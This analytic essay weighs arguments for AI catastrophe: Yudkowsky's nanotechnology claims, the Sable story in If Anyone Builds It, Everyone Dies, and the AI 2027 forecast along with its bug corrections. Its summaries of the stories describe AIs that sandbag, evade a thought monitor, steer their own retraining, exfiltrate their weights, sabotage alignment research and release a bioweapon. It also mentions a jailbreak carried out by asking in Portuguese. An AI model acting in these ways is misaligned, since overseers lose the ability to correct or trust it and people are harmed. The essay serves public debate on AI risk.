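titotal wrote a replacement for the disputed claim to help Yudkowsky make his case correctly. In this version, proteins are chains held in shape by various forces, some of them weak, whereas Drexler's machines could be solid crystal with no weak links. Yudkowsky's conclusion that machines much tougher than living cells are physically possible follows just as well from the replacement, so it didn't depend on the mistake about bonds. The mistake still mattered because readers who know chemistry may stop listening when they notice it, and titotal feared that the movement would be left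 with people who don't check its claims.

He also made an objection that no rewording can fix. Enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells, work because they are flexible. They hold a molecule lightly, change shape around it and let it go. The tool meant to place carbon on diamond formed bonds so strong that it couldn't release the carbon. Toughness helps a machine survive and cut through cells, but it doesn't help the machine copy itself.

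### Boilers, sandbars and sabotage

One reader of the first article commented that killing everyone wouldn't require diamond, because highly engineered bacteria would be enough. Someone asked for details and was told that publishing them would be dangerous. Another reader then said he knew how to stop any engineered bacteria but couldn't explain how, for the same reason. The secrecy may well be justified, but it prevents outsiders from examining the bacteria scenario as closely as titotal examined the diamond one, so they can't fully accept it.

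A third reader responded to the switch from diamond to bacteria with a story about a ship. Alice says ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on steel and heat, shows that the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. The reader wrote that Alice could still be right, but that people should notice that her reason has changed and believe her somewhat less.

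Somebody objected that this gets the original theory wrong. Alice had warned of sabotage, and she mentioned the boilers only as one possibility when people asked how anyone could sabotage a ship. They were never her reason for expecting the ship to sink. The first reader still disagreed, arguing that if people warn about a lone saboteur and always say he will blow up the boilers, learning that he can't is at least some evidence that he is less dangerous than they thought.

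Another participant made the saboteur MacGyver, the television hero who can improvise a way out of anything. He said that his estimate of the danger was 56.4% both before and after he read Bob's reply, and that the argument didn't depend on the boilers. The response was to imagine that people had proposed the ten clearest ways they could think of for MacGyver to sink the ship, and that none of them worked. That ought to lower anyone's estimate, so the failure of one should lower it by a smaller amount.

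The thread also included a comparison with chess. Suppose you predict the ten moves a much stronger player will use to win from a certain position, then try them yourself and lose. Your loss is little evidence about the stronger player, who would have found better moves. Kokotajlo argued similarly that Yudkowsky's failed guess, as an amateur, about how to make nanotechnology was very little evidence about what superintelligences could do. People in the 19th century could have predicted flying machines without knowing how to build one. But we are confident in strong chess players because we have watched them beat weak ones thousands of times, not because anyone can predict their moves. Nobody has watched a superintelligence take on humanity, so concrete plans such as the nanofactory are part of the reason for thinking it would win, and when one fails, the case is somewhat weaker.

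How much of the argument fails without nanotechnology also depends on its conclusion. One commenter observed that easy nanotechnology is central to the story in which everyone dies without warning. An AI that can build new computers and weapons out of air doesn't need mines, power stations or chip factories, and nobody would see it preparing. An AI that does need them has to take them over or keep people alive to run them, which takes longer and gives people more chances to notice. The claim that a hostile superintelligence would win overnight therefore depends on some technology like diamond machines, though the claim that it would eventually win may not.

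### Ten routes

The readers' disagreement about the ship is clearer with numbers. Suppose a hostile superintelligence has ten possible ways to kill everyone, each with a 27.5% chance of working. These figures are invented to show how the answer depends on the assumptions.

We first assume that the routes are independent and that we are sure of the 27.5%. Each route fails with probability 0.725, so all ten fail with probability 0.725¹⁰, or about 4%, and the chance that at least one works is 96%. If an investigation rules out one route, the other nine all fail with probability 0.725⁹, or 5.5%, so the chance that at least one works drops by about one and a half percentage points, to just over 94%. The man who stayed at 56.4% said he would have reported a change of 0.1 points, and under these assumptions the drop is smaller than that only if there are at least 19 routes.

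Now assume that we don't know how hard such things are in general. Perhaps routes are easy, and each has a 50% chance of working. Perhaps they are hard, and each has a 5% chance. If we consider the two possibilities equally likely, any single route still has a 27.5% chance (halfway between 50% and 5%), but the total comes out differently:

- **Before the investigation.** If routes are easy, at least one of the ten works with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If they are hard, the probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. The average is 70%.
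- **What the failure tells us.** The showcased route fails half the time in the easy case and 95% of the time in the hard case. By Bayes' rule, the probability that routes are easy falls from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95), or 34.5%. The probability that they are hard rises to 65.5%.
- **After the investigation.** Nine routes remain. At least one works with probability 99.8% if they are easy and 37.0% if they are hard. Weighting these by the new probabilities gives 0.345 × 99.8% + 0.655 × 37.0%, or 59%.

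The drop is now 11 points, mostly because of the evidence that the remaining nine routes are probably harder than we had thought. Losing one route accounts for very little of it. Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, drew this kind of inference in her comment on titotal's article, writing that she would be surprised if nanotechnology were the only theoretical threat that engineering problems made very unlikely in practice. Kokotajlo told her that she was drawing the wrong conclusion. In terms of the example, he was already fairly sure that routes are easy for a million superintelligences, so he had little reason to change his estimate.

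The drop is larger if the proponents presented their best example. Suppose the chosen route had a 90% chance of working in the easy case and 10% in the hard case, while the other nine are as before. The chance that at least one route works starts at 72%. If the favourite fails, the probability that routes are easy falls to 10%, because the favourite had only a 10% chance of failing in the easy case, and the chance that at least one route works falls to 43%. Yudkowsky said that he chose nanotechnology because of the detailed analysis behind it, which suggests that he considered it one of his better-supported examples. If he had picked it only because it was vivid, its failure would be weaker evidence against the other routes.

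An unfavourable investigation doesn't prove that a route would fail, either, and titotal didn't claim to have proved that the machines are impossible. In the earlier version where all ten routes are alike, investigators might reject 90% of the routes that wouldn't work but also, by mistake, 30% of those that would. A rejection would then lower the total only from 70% to 63%.

The size of the drop also depends on why the nanotechnology route fails. Moriarty's trouble with the microscope tip is specific to diamond and hardly bears on other routes. The slowness of experiments would affect any plan that requires new technology, including a new disease, but would do much less to stop an AI that worked by persuading people or breaking into computers. The real routes are therefore neither fully independent nor all easy or hard together, so a sensible drop lies somewhere between the extremes.

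All these percentages are also conditional on somebody building a superintelligence that wants to kill everyone, or at least doesn't mind doing so. The overall risk is each percentage multiplied by the chance of that happening. If that chance is 20%, a fall from 70% to 59% lowers the overall risk from 14% to about 12%. Most of the other points on MIRI's list are about why Yudkowsky thinks the chance is far higher than 20%, and they don't depend on the chemistry of diamond.

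## The Sable story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky returned to self-copying machines in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 New York Times bestseller written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable, which this time wins before it builds any such machines. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to judge the book by the argument that precedes the story. Some reviewers answered that the story reveals an assumption the argument needs, while others complained that the argument is too vague to test.

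### The argument and the story

Part I of the book, which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out clearly, argues roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will eventually be able to build superintelligence, because physics permits it and companies expect to profit from it.
2. Engineers grow AI systems rather than designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read off from those numbers how the system will behave.
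3. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program pursues a win.
4. The goals won't be the ones its developers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and it produced people who crave ice cream.
5. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans and would easily defeat them.

The conclusion applies to any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Chapter 10, which comes after the story, adds another important step, that engineers will get only one chance to align a superintelligence.

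In the story, a company called Galvanic sets Sable to work on mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs. Sable has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words. It also has "parallel scaling", meaning it thinks better when it runs on more machines. During the night its way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarm for dangerous thoughts doesn't go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but it holds back to avoid attention. It also shapes its answers so that the next round of training will strengthen its new aims.

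Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) summarises what happens next. Copies of Sable steal the numbers that define the model, pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency, and set up an unmonitored copy. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a slight cold but, a month later, gives each infected person an average of twelve different cancers. People give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures and let AI do the work of the sick. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs anyone.

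### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, that each added detail makes a story about the future more likely to be wrong. They would have preferred to tell ten stories, or a hundred, that all end in ruin. They call an endpoint an "easy call" when almost every path leads to it, even if nobody can say which path the world will take. They add that the arguments in Part I "are what ultimately carry the case".

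Some outcomes are predictable in this way. Suppose a gambler with 100 chips keeps betting one chip at a time on red at a roulette wheel and never stops. Each bet wins with probability 18/37, or 48.6%. Nobody can predict the order of his wins and losses, but he is certain to go broke eventually. A critic could show that one particular sequence of bets was very unlikely without casting any doubt on that outcome. But the outcome does depend on the odds of each bet. If he won 51% of the time, the chance that he ever went broke would be (0.49/0.51)¹⁰⁰, or less than 2%.

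The book's prediction depends on whether people can learn to align AI before they build one they can't stop. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sketches three other ways the story could begin. AI might get much better at learning from experience, or progress might stall for years until somebody finds a new algorithm. Or, without any breakthrough, people might patch each fault as AI spreads through the economy, until the AIs become able to push humanity aside by acting together. An objection to Sable's sixteen-hour night doesn't apply to these alternatives. But each of them leads to ruin only if the methods that worked on weaker AI fail on stronger AI, and a reader who doubts that they will fail would have little reason to be persuaded by more stories of this kind.

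Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story of their own. In their experience, the AI in optimistic stories is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Asking optimists for details too is fair, but a reader must already accept much of the book's argument to agree that the hopeful details are unrealistic.

### Complaints about the plot

Alexander, who had worked on *AI 2027*, called the Sable story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He still takes the danger seriously: he recommends the book and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at somewhere under 25%. But he thought the hacking, the bioweapon and the users who believe Sable is their boyfriend gave readers needless chances to say that it all sounded crazy. In his view, companies would hand the economy over to AI anyway because it made business sense. If he is right, the bioweapon is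 incidental, since Sable could gain the same power without it.

Alexander had a more serious objection to parallel scaling, which he called a deus ex machina. Many people who worry about AI expect several competing systems to improve gradually over years. Parallel scaling lets one system go from safe to dangerous in a night, a jump that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and the others doubt. If they think such an invention is likely, Alexander argued, their disagreement with everyone else depends on it and they should have defended it. If they don't, he couldn't see why they had included it.

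Kraus objected that Sable meets too little resistance. More caution about the strange new way of thinking, better security at Galvanic or stricter controls at biology laboratories might each have stopped it. Each of these would close only one route, and If Anyone Builds It stresses that Sable has many. Kraus also doubted that the whole world would be so careless as to have no meaningful AI regulations and never suspect an AI during years of plague. Widespread vigilance would obstruct most routes at once, so this objection comes much closer to the core mechanism. If Anyone Builds It answers that Galvanic is fairly careful, to give Sable a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because that is realistic.

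### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Clara Collier wrote that "details matter" in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for Asterisk magazine. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier argued that such a drastic policy makes sense only if the danger comes from a single AI that appears suddenly and that nothing else can restrain. If AI improves continuously, she argued, people can study weaker systems and learn from their mistakes. She therefore considered a fast takeoff essential both to the Sable story and to Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty that everyone would die, and complained that they barely defend it. After reading an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her he didn't think his arguments depended on a fast takeoff.

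Max Harms, who works at MIRI, published a rebuttal on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI discuss it. He wrote that the authors deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until humanity had lost control, to show that the argument didn't need an intelligence explosion. The nanotechnology also comes only after that point. He added that continuous progress need not be slow, citing *AI 2027*, which extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

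Collier replied that her wording had been too extreme, and now claimed only that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier systems. As support, she said that Sable wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape, and that it develops its language of numbers by itself after a single technical breakthrough. Another commenter checked these claims and found that, in the book, Galvanic's engineers built the number language into Sable, there were three technical advances rather than one, and AI models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining as far back as 2024. The commenter agreed that Sable's success in steering its own training was new.

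A third participant showed that her argument could still hold after the corrections. Sable does develop a new way of thinking that night, even though it doesn't invent the number language. The new way of thinking makes it more capable and defeats the alarm, so the story still contains a sudden jump in ability that breaks Galvanic's oversight.

The same participant then suggested alternatives to the jump. Sable's thinking could change in a way that confused the alarm without making Sable any smarter. Galvanic could relax its safeguards as a test, then leave them relaxed because Sable behaved well. Even a model that thought in plain English could learn sarcasm and evade an overseer that didn't recognise it. The book gives a real example of this kind of failure. Companies trained language models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around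 the refusals by asking in Portuguese.

These substitutes make it plausible that oversight could fail without a sudden jump in ability. But for disaster to follow, oversight must also fail in a system strong enough to take over. If oversight fails often in weaker systems, as it did with the recipes, people can notice the failures and fix them.

### One try

Harms and Collier disagreed about whether gradual progress would give people more than one try. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers have plenty of experience with spacecraft, but they would still get only one attempt to deflect it. He argued that people may learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover, but that this wouldn't count as an attempt to align a superintelligence. Collier objected that Harms had assumed the hard part by defining the superintelligence as capable of taking over the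 world. She doubted that any particular level of intelligence guarantees a successful takeover, because success also depends on how people and other AIs respond.

In an invented example, the first AI able to take over has an 80% chance of being misaligned if its builders have learned nothing useful from its predecessors. Five weaker generations come first, and the lessons from each cut that chance by 30%, leaving 0.8 × 0.7⁵, or about 13%. If the lessons don't carry over, the chance stays at 80%. There is only one critical attempt either way, as Harms says, but Collier is right that the practice beforehand can matter a great deal.

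Slow progress doesn't guarantee that the practice will help. Russell's coffee robot, for example, behaves well only while an attack on its human is more than 1% likely to backfire. If that risk falls smoothly from 5% to 0.5% as the robot improves, its behaviour stays perfect until the risk drops below 1%, and then it attacks. Harms similarly wrote that weaker AIs might avoid scheming simply because it wouldn't get them what they want. The speed of takeoff therefore matters less than whether weaker systems reveal the faults of stronger ones, which a slow takeoff makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

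Another commenter rejected the idea of a single critical system. The commenter argued that if people genetically engineered each generation to be slightly more intelligent, the enhanced humans would gradually gain power, and there would be no single moment when somebody created "the superhuman". AI systems could take over more and more of the world's work in the same way, with people correcting mistakes as they went. Somebody replied that a gradual loss of control might also be hard to reverse, because the economy would come to depend on AI long before anyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

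By the end, Harms agreed the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He thought it might be easy to predict that a misaligned superintelligence would win, but not how good people will be at alignment when somebody builds one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in another sympathetic *Book Review*, would add "probably" before "dies". Collier said she would accept that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. That weaker claim doesn't depend on a sudden jump, but the certainty in the title requires a jump or some other reason people couldn't learn enough in time.

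Collier also suspected that the kind of bioengineering in MIRI's stories would fail because data are scarce and simulations inaccurate, and the biologists she asked thought it would take many rounds of slow experiments. Kraus reports Yudkowsky and Soares's answer that a superintelligence would extract more from existing data, design its inventions to tolerate uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. This answer is more convincing for a vast superintelligence than for Sable, which is only moderately superhuman when it makes the virus. But Sable has access to laboratories, so the need for slow experiments would mainly give people more time to catch it.

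### Sable without the new inventions

In March 2026, AI in Context, the YouTube channel of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, released a film that retells the Sable story. The channel had already made a popular video about *AI 2027*. In *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) write that they felt they had been "circling around the central message". 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) identifies that message as the argument that the current path to superintelligence will kill everyone.

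The film amounts to a substitution test, because its makers changed many of the disputed details and published a list of the changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.... They wanted a simpler story that would fit into 40 minutes and an AI closer to existing language models:

| In the book | In the film |
|---|---|
| Sable reasons in lists of numbers | It reasons in tokens, the pieces of text that language models use |
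| One mind thinks across all the GPUs | Many separate copies run at once |
| Sable shapes its answers to influence its next round of training | It retrains itself directly |

The film also leaves out parallel scaling. AI in Context concludes that more capable versions of today's technology might be enough for a risky scenario, without major new inventions. This answers Alexander's complaint well, provided that the film's version of the story is plausible in its own right.

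But the substitutes create difficulties that the originals avoided. If Sable reasons in text, its overseers can read what it is thinking, so the story needs another explanation for why they don't stop it. Sarcasm or coded language might hide its thinking, but overseers are more likely to understand those than lists of numbers. If Sable is many separate copies, it is less obvious that they would all cooperate, and Collier had already questioned that cooperation in the book's version. The film is some evidence that the argument doesn't depend on a particular invention, but it can't show how likely oversight is to fail, because the scriptwriters decide whether it does.

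### The charge that nobody can test the theory

A theory that survives the loss of every detail may be robust, or it may be compatible with whatever happens. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering the second kind. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence, and they say the book doesn't offer one. They don't ask for evidence from an existing superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

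Barnett and colleagues point out that the main chapter on misalignment contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words and a discussion of an imaginary AI called Mink that runs to over 1,400 words, but almost no empirical research. The book's online supplement does list some real misbehaviour as evidence that AIs have "alien drives", including cheating on coding tasks, excessive flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

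Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals, because training rewards a chatbot for seeming friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison shows that a long list of possible motives doesn't make the sinister ones likely. But we trust the coworker partly because we have known many people who brought in cookies, and we have no such experience with superintelligences.

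They also dispute the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only indirectly, through genes that contain very little of what the brain will learn. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They therefore think it is more like a person's learning than like evolution, and that people tend to absorb the values they grow up with. Finally, they argue that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems they found.

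When somebody reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers defended the book's conclusion. One wrote that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it in weaker ones, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another said that gradient descent may adjust every connection, but that engineers steer it with fairly simple scoring rules, so they have much less control in practice than the essay implies.

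A third reader thought the argument about alien goals was a distraction, because a superintelligence with perfectly human but selfish goals would be dangerous too. Selfish human goals can replace alien ones in the argument that such a system could take over, but they give less support to the claim that everyone would die, since a selfish human might still want other people around. Someone else objected that the argument would then no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's.

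It may also be too early to call the misbehaviour either human or alien. In the discussion of Collier's review, a commenter from MIRI described a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues on flattery in language models. A popular explanation is that models flatter people because human raters reward it. When the researchers selected answers using a model of those raters' preferences, only one of three kinds of flattery increased. Two of the three increased during reinforcement learning, but there was already a good deal of flattery before it began. The commenter concluded that nobody yet knows why models flatter people.

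The charge is too broad if it covers the whole theory. The claim that safety training fails to carry over to unfamiliar situations is testable, and the Portuguese requests are one test of it. But successful tests don't confirm everything else Yudkowsky believes. One reader of the essay pointed out that researchers knew about badly specified rewards long before Yudkowsky wrote about AI. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for heading towards a goal but lost none for heading away, so it rode in circles.

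No one can safely test the last step, in which a superintelligence kills everyone, or the optimistic claim that people will be able to keep correcting AI all the way to superintelligence. This doesn't make either claim false, but it is a good reason not to be nearly certain of either. In *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*..., a writer who takes the danger seriously agrees with the complaint about testability, and is wary of assigning high probabilities to doom because pessimists disagree with one another.

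### Regression to the inscrutable

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a related complaint about people who study extinction risks. He says they "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks", which he calls *regression to the inscrutable*. He explained the idea in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast. When people examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, they found that each was unlikely to kill everyone. He could name only one mammal species that disease had driven to extinction, a rat on a single island. People now give their highest estimates to future biotechnology and AI, which are much harder to examine. Thorstad thinks they should have lowered those estimates too when the risks they could check proved smaller than feared.

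His interviewers objected that if there is a large risk of extinction, it must come from whatever nobody has been able to rule out. Thorstad agreed with that conditional but saw no independent evidence that the risk is large. Gibert compared the situation to a book of 50 sentences. If you know that one sentence is false and the first 49 turn out to be true, the last must be false. But if you don't know whether the book contains a mistake, finding 49 true sentences makes a mistake less likely. Thorstad accepted the comparison and said that extinction risk is like the second case.

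The comparison works best when the same person wrote the sentences. Asteroids and AI have very little in common, so the rarity of large asteroids is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would keep people alive. But failed warnings are evidence about the people who issued them. Thorstad recalls that Yudkowsky once feared nanotechnology so much that he founded an institute to build superintelligence as the only protection against it, and later decided that superintelligence would kill everyone. Pierson pointed out that the same community had also warned about pandemics before COVID and about AI before most people took it seriously. Thorstad replied that they had warned of pandemics and AI that could end humanity, and neither has done so. That is a fair way to count their predictions, but if a prediction of extinction came true, no one would be left to count it.

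Pierson also cited surveys in which expert forecasters put the risk of extinction this century at about 1%, and specialists in the relevant fields put it at about 5%. Thorstad answered that individual estimates vary widely, and that forecasters who do well over a year or two haven't shown that they can predict extinction. Averaging doesn't solve this, because a few high answers can dominate the result. If nine people say 0.01% and one says 10%, the average is about 1%, a hundred times what most of them believe. The median is still 0.01%, but the nine who gave that answer could be wrong.

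## AI 2027: errors in the timeline model and the case for danger

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, narrates the following few years of AI almost month by month and makes testable forecasts of computing power, coding ability and the speed of research. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. In June titotal, the physicist who had examined the diamond nanobots, went through the code behind the dates and judged the forecasting model poor. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted some of his corrections and later moved their dates back, then moved them forward again in November 2026.

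### Four claims in one story

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarizes its plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. An American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research through 2026. Early in 2027 its AI comes close to fully automating coding, and China steals the model. Over the rest of that year each generation of AI helps build the next, until the company has a superintelligence. The AIs have aims of their own by then, and staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research. Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and people from the company votes on whether to slow down.

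The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and the AIs align their successors to themselves, spread through government and industry, and run nearly everything by 2030, when they kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

The plot combines four claims:

1. Within a few years, AI can do the work of the best human programmers.
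2. Automated coding sets off a feedback loop, in which better AI does faster research and faster research produces better AI.
3. The systems that come out of the loop are misaligned.
4. People hand these systems control anyway, because they are useful and rivals are doing the same.

A company could automate coding and still have too few chips for experiments, which would hold its research back. The loop could also run at full speed and produce a superintelligence that does what people want. Evidence about one of these claims may therefore have little bearing on the others.

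Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but they give readers less to argue with. The team tried to choose the most likely option for the large questions, such as the timing, the misalignment and the role of governments, and then added details they knew were unlikely. For instance, the AIs in the story come to value for their own sake the kinds of things that, under instrumental convergence, would be useful as means to other goals. Lifland recalled giving that exact outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A critic who calls it improbable agrees with him but hasn't rebutted the claim about misalignment, which requires only that the AIs end up with some goal nobody intended.

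A writer who always picks the most likely next event will leave out surprises, even those that are likely to happen eventually. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, this writer will never include it, yet it has an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years (1 − 0.97⁶⁰). Lifland thought the team should probably have included more wild events, although each one "gives more ammo for critics". The calculation is a fair defence of including surprises, but it doesn't make any particular surprise more credible.

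### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecasting model estimated when a company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods started from METR's measurements of *time horizon*. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. AI 2027 set the horizon at 15 minutes in 2025, assumed it would double in about 4.5 months, and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

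In roughly 40% of the simulated futures, every doubling took the same time. In another 40% or so, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the second took 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. titotal added up these shrinking intervals:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon doubles infinitely many times within 45 months, so it becomes infinite at month 45. After *t* months the horizon is H₀ × (1 − t/45)^−6.58, where H₀ is the starting horizon. Changing H₀ doesn't change when the horizon becomes infinite. For 2030, titotal got an answer that was partly negative and partly imaginary.

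The measured time horizon has little effect on when this curve reaches a superhuman coder. The curve takes 29 months to double ten times, from 15 minutes to 256 hours. That is about a month and a half of full-time work, which one of the forecasters considered enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set the bar at ten years of work, some 80 times higher, and the curve gets there only about eight months later. If the starting horizon is 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve still reaches 256 hours in just under 45 months. With doublings of constant length, the same change would delay the forecast by more than 13 years.

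A Reddit user called mambo-12345 ran the AI 2027 simulation with the 15-nanosecond time horizon. The most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035. The median moved because many of the simulated futures use a constant doubling time. But a forecast that supposedly rests on what AI can do today shouldn't still peak in 2026 when its starting point is an AI that can't do anything.

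titotal allowed that a curve with an infinity in it may still be a good approximation over a short period. He wanted evidence for this particular curve, and he found the authors' reasons thin. They had argued that a person needs less additional skill to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. They hadn't measured this, and titotal doubted that it held for language models, which have many more examples of short tasks to learn from. METR had also seen faster doublings in 2024 and 2025, but a great many curves fit a recent increase in speed. Lifland agreed to withdraw another argument, about companies releasing models sooner after training, because it pointed the other way.

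### Nine months, and twenty-seven

The AI 2027 team published a full reply in December 2025. They disagreed with most of the criticisms and stood by the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, because no task is too long for it. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing, the horizon has to grow faster than any ordinary exponential. They now thought they should have given this kind of growth more weight than their original 45%.

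This is a good argument that the curve goes to infinity at some point, if AI ever becomes that capable, but it doesn't establish when. The date depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each takes 5% less, the curve reaches infinity in 90 months, and if each takes 20% less, it does so in 22.5 months. The AI 2027 timeline model had included no uncertainty on that number, which was one of titotal's main complaints.

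They did accept that the model contained outright mistakes, and they paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. titotal had noticed that the model fitted the past badly when he ran it backwards. They traced this largely to a bug and admitted that they had never made this check before publishing. They fixed everything the two critics had reported, along with a few small problems they had found themselves. With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. titotal's direct corrections account for nine of the 27 months by which the median moved.

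Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, based on an intuition that AI already seemed good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so the main thing missing was training on long tasks. The team finished the timeline forecast late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and the forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The bugs therefore couldn't undermine the original reason for choosing 2027, which predated the code. But readers who trusted the date because a simulation supported it were relying on something that had contributed very little to the choice. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

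### Urgency and danger

The feedback loop, the misalignment and the handover of control in AI 2027 would be just as credible if the date were 2029 or 2035. None of titotal's corrections to the time-horizon curve concerns what goals an AI would have or whether a government would put one in charge of its army, so they don't show that superhuman AI would be safe.

A different conclusion, that people have almost no time left, did depend on the date. A fall from 55% to 30% is a large change for anyone deciding whether to drop other plans. The forecasters replied that 30% is still high enough to justify planning, and that people who refuse to use a model have to rely on intuition instead. Both points are reasonable, although a 30% estimate from a curve whose shape is in dispute deserves less trust than one from a weather forecast.

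A later date should also make the disaster somewhat less likely. Suppose researchers will find a dependable way to align such systems at the end of 2029. A superhuman coder in August 2027 would arrive more than two years before the solution, while one in November 2029 would arrive at about the same time. The story depends on such a shortage of time. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain has only a few months' lead over China, and Lifland said that the company got luckier than it had any right to expect. The team tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but couldn't find realistic politics for it. With more years before the critical moment, that ending might be easier to write.

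### Critics with other targets

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to the scenario in July 2025 and mostly set aside its dates. He asked why the attacker's technology improves so much while everybody else's hardly changes. If an AI could design an unstoppable plague by 2030, the world would presumably also have far better medicine, air filtering and early detection of new diseases. People could also use AI to protect their computers and to warn them when another AI is manipulating them.

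Better defences against disease would not be enough to rebut *AI 2027*. Lifland called the outcome overdetermined once misaligned AIs are running everything, and the bioweapon is only the method the team happened to write down. An AI that already controls the factories and the police has other ways to kill people. But Buterin's objection also applies earlier in the story, when the AI still has to gain that control against opponents who have good AI of their own. The objection holds if the defenders' AI is loyal to them, but in *AI 2027* both the American and Chinese systems are misaligned, and the two countries' peace deal serves the machines. So the disagreement about defences depends largely on how widespread misalignment would be, which titotal's arithmetic doesn't address.

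The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long considered language models too unreliable to lead to general intelligence, so he doubted the scenario's technology as well as its schedule. He also objected that the scenario requires many steps to all happen, which is the problem with added detail that Tversky and Kahneman described. If Marcus is right about the technology, fixing the timeline model's errors would not make the claim about automated coding true, and the feedback loop would not start, at least until someone invents a better method. His doubt about the technology is therefore a broader objection than titotal's, but events in 2026 have made it harder to maintain, especially for programming.

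### Keeping score

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's dated predictions with actual progress and found in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

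By August the AI Futures Project, which the authors run, estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also listed predictions that had missed. China had not merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project, and surveys did not show the predicted rise in public attention to AI. Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the people who build it, was the weakest of the main measures and the one closest to the feedback loop.

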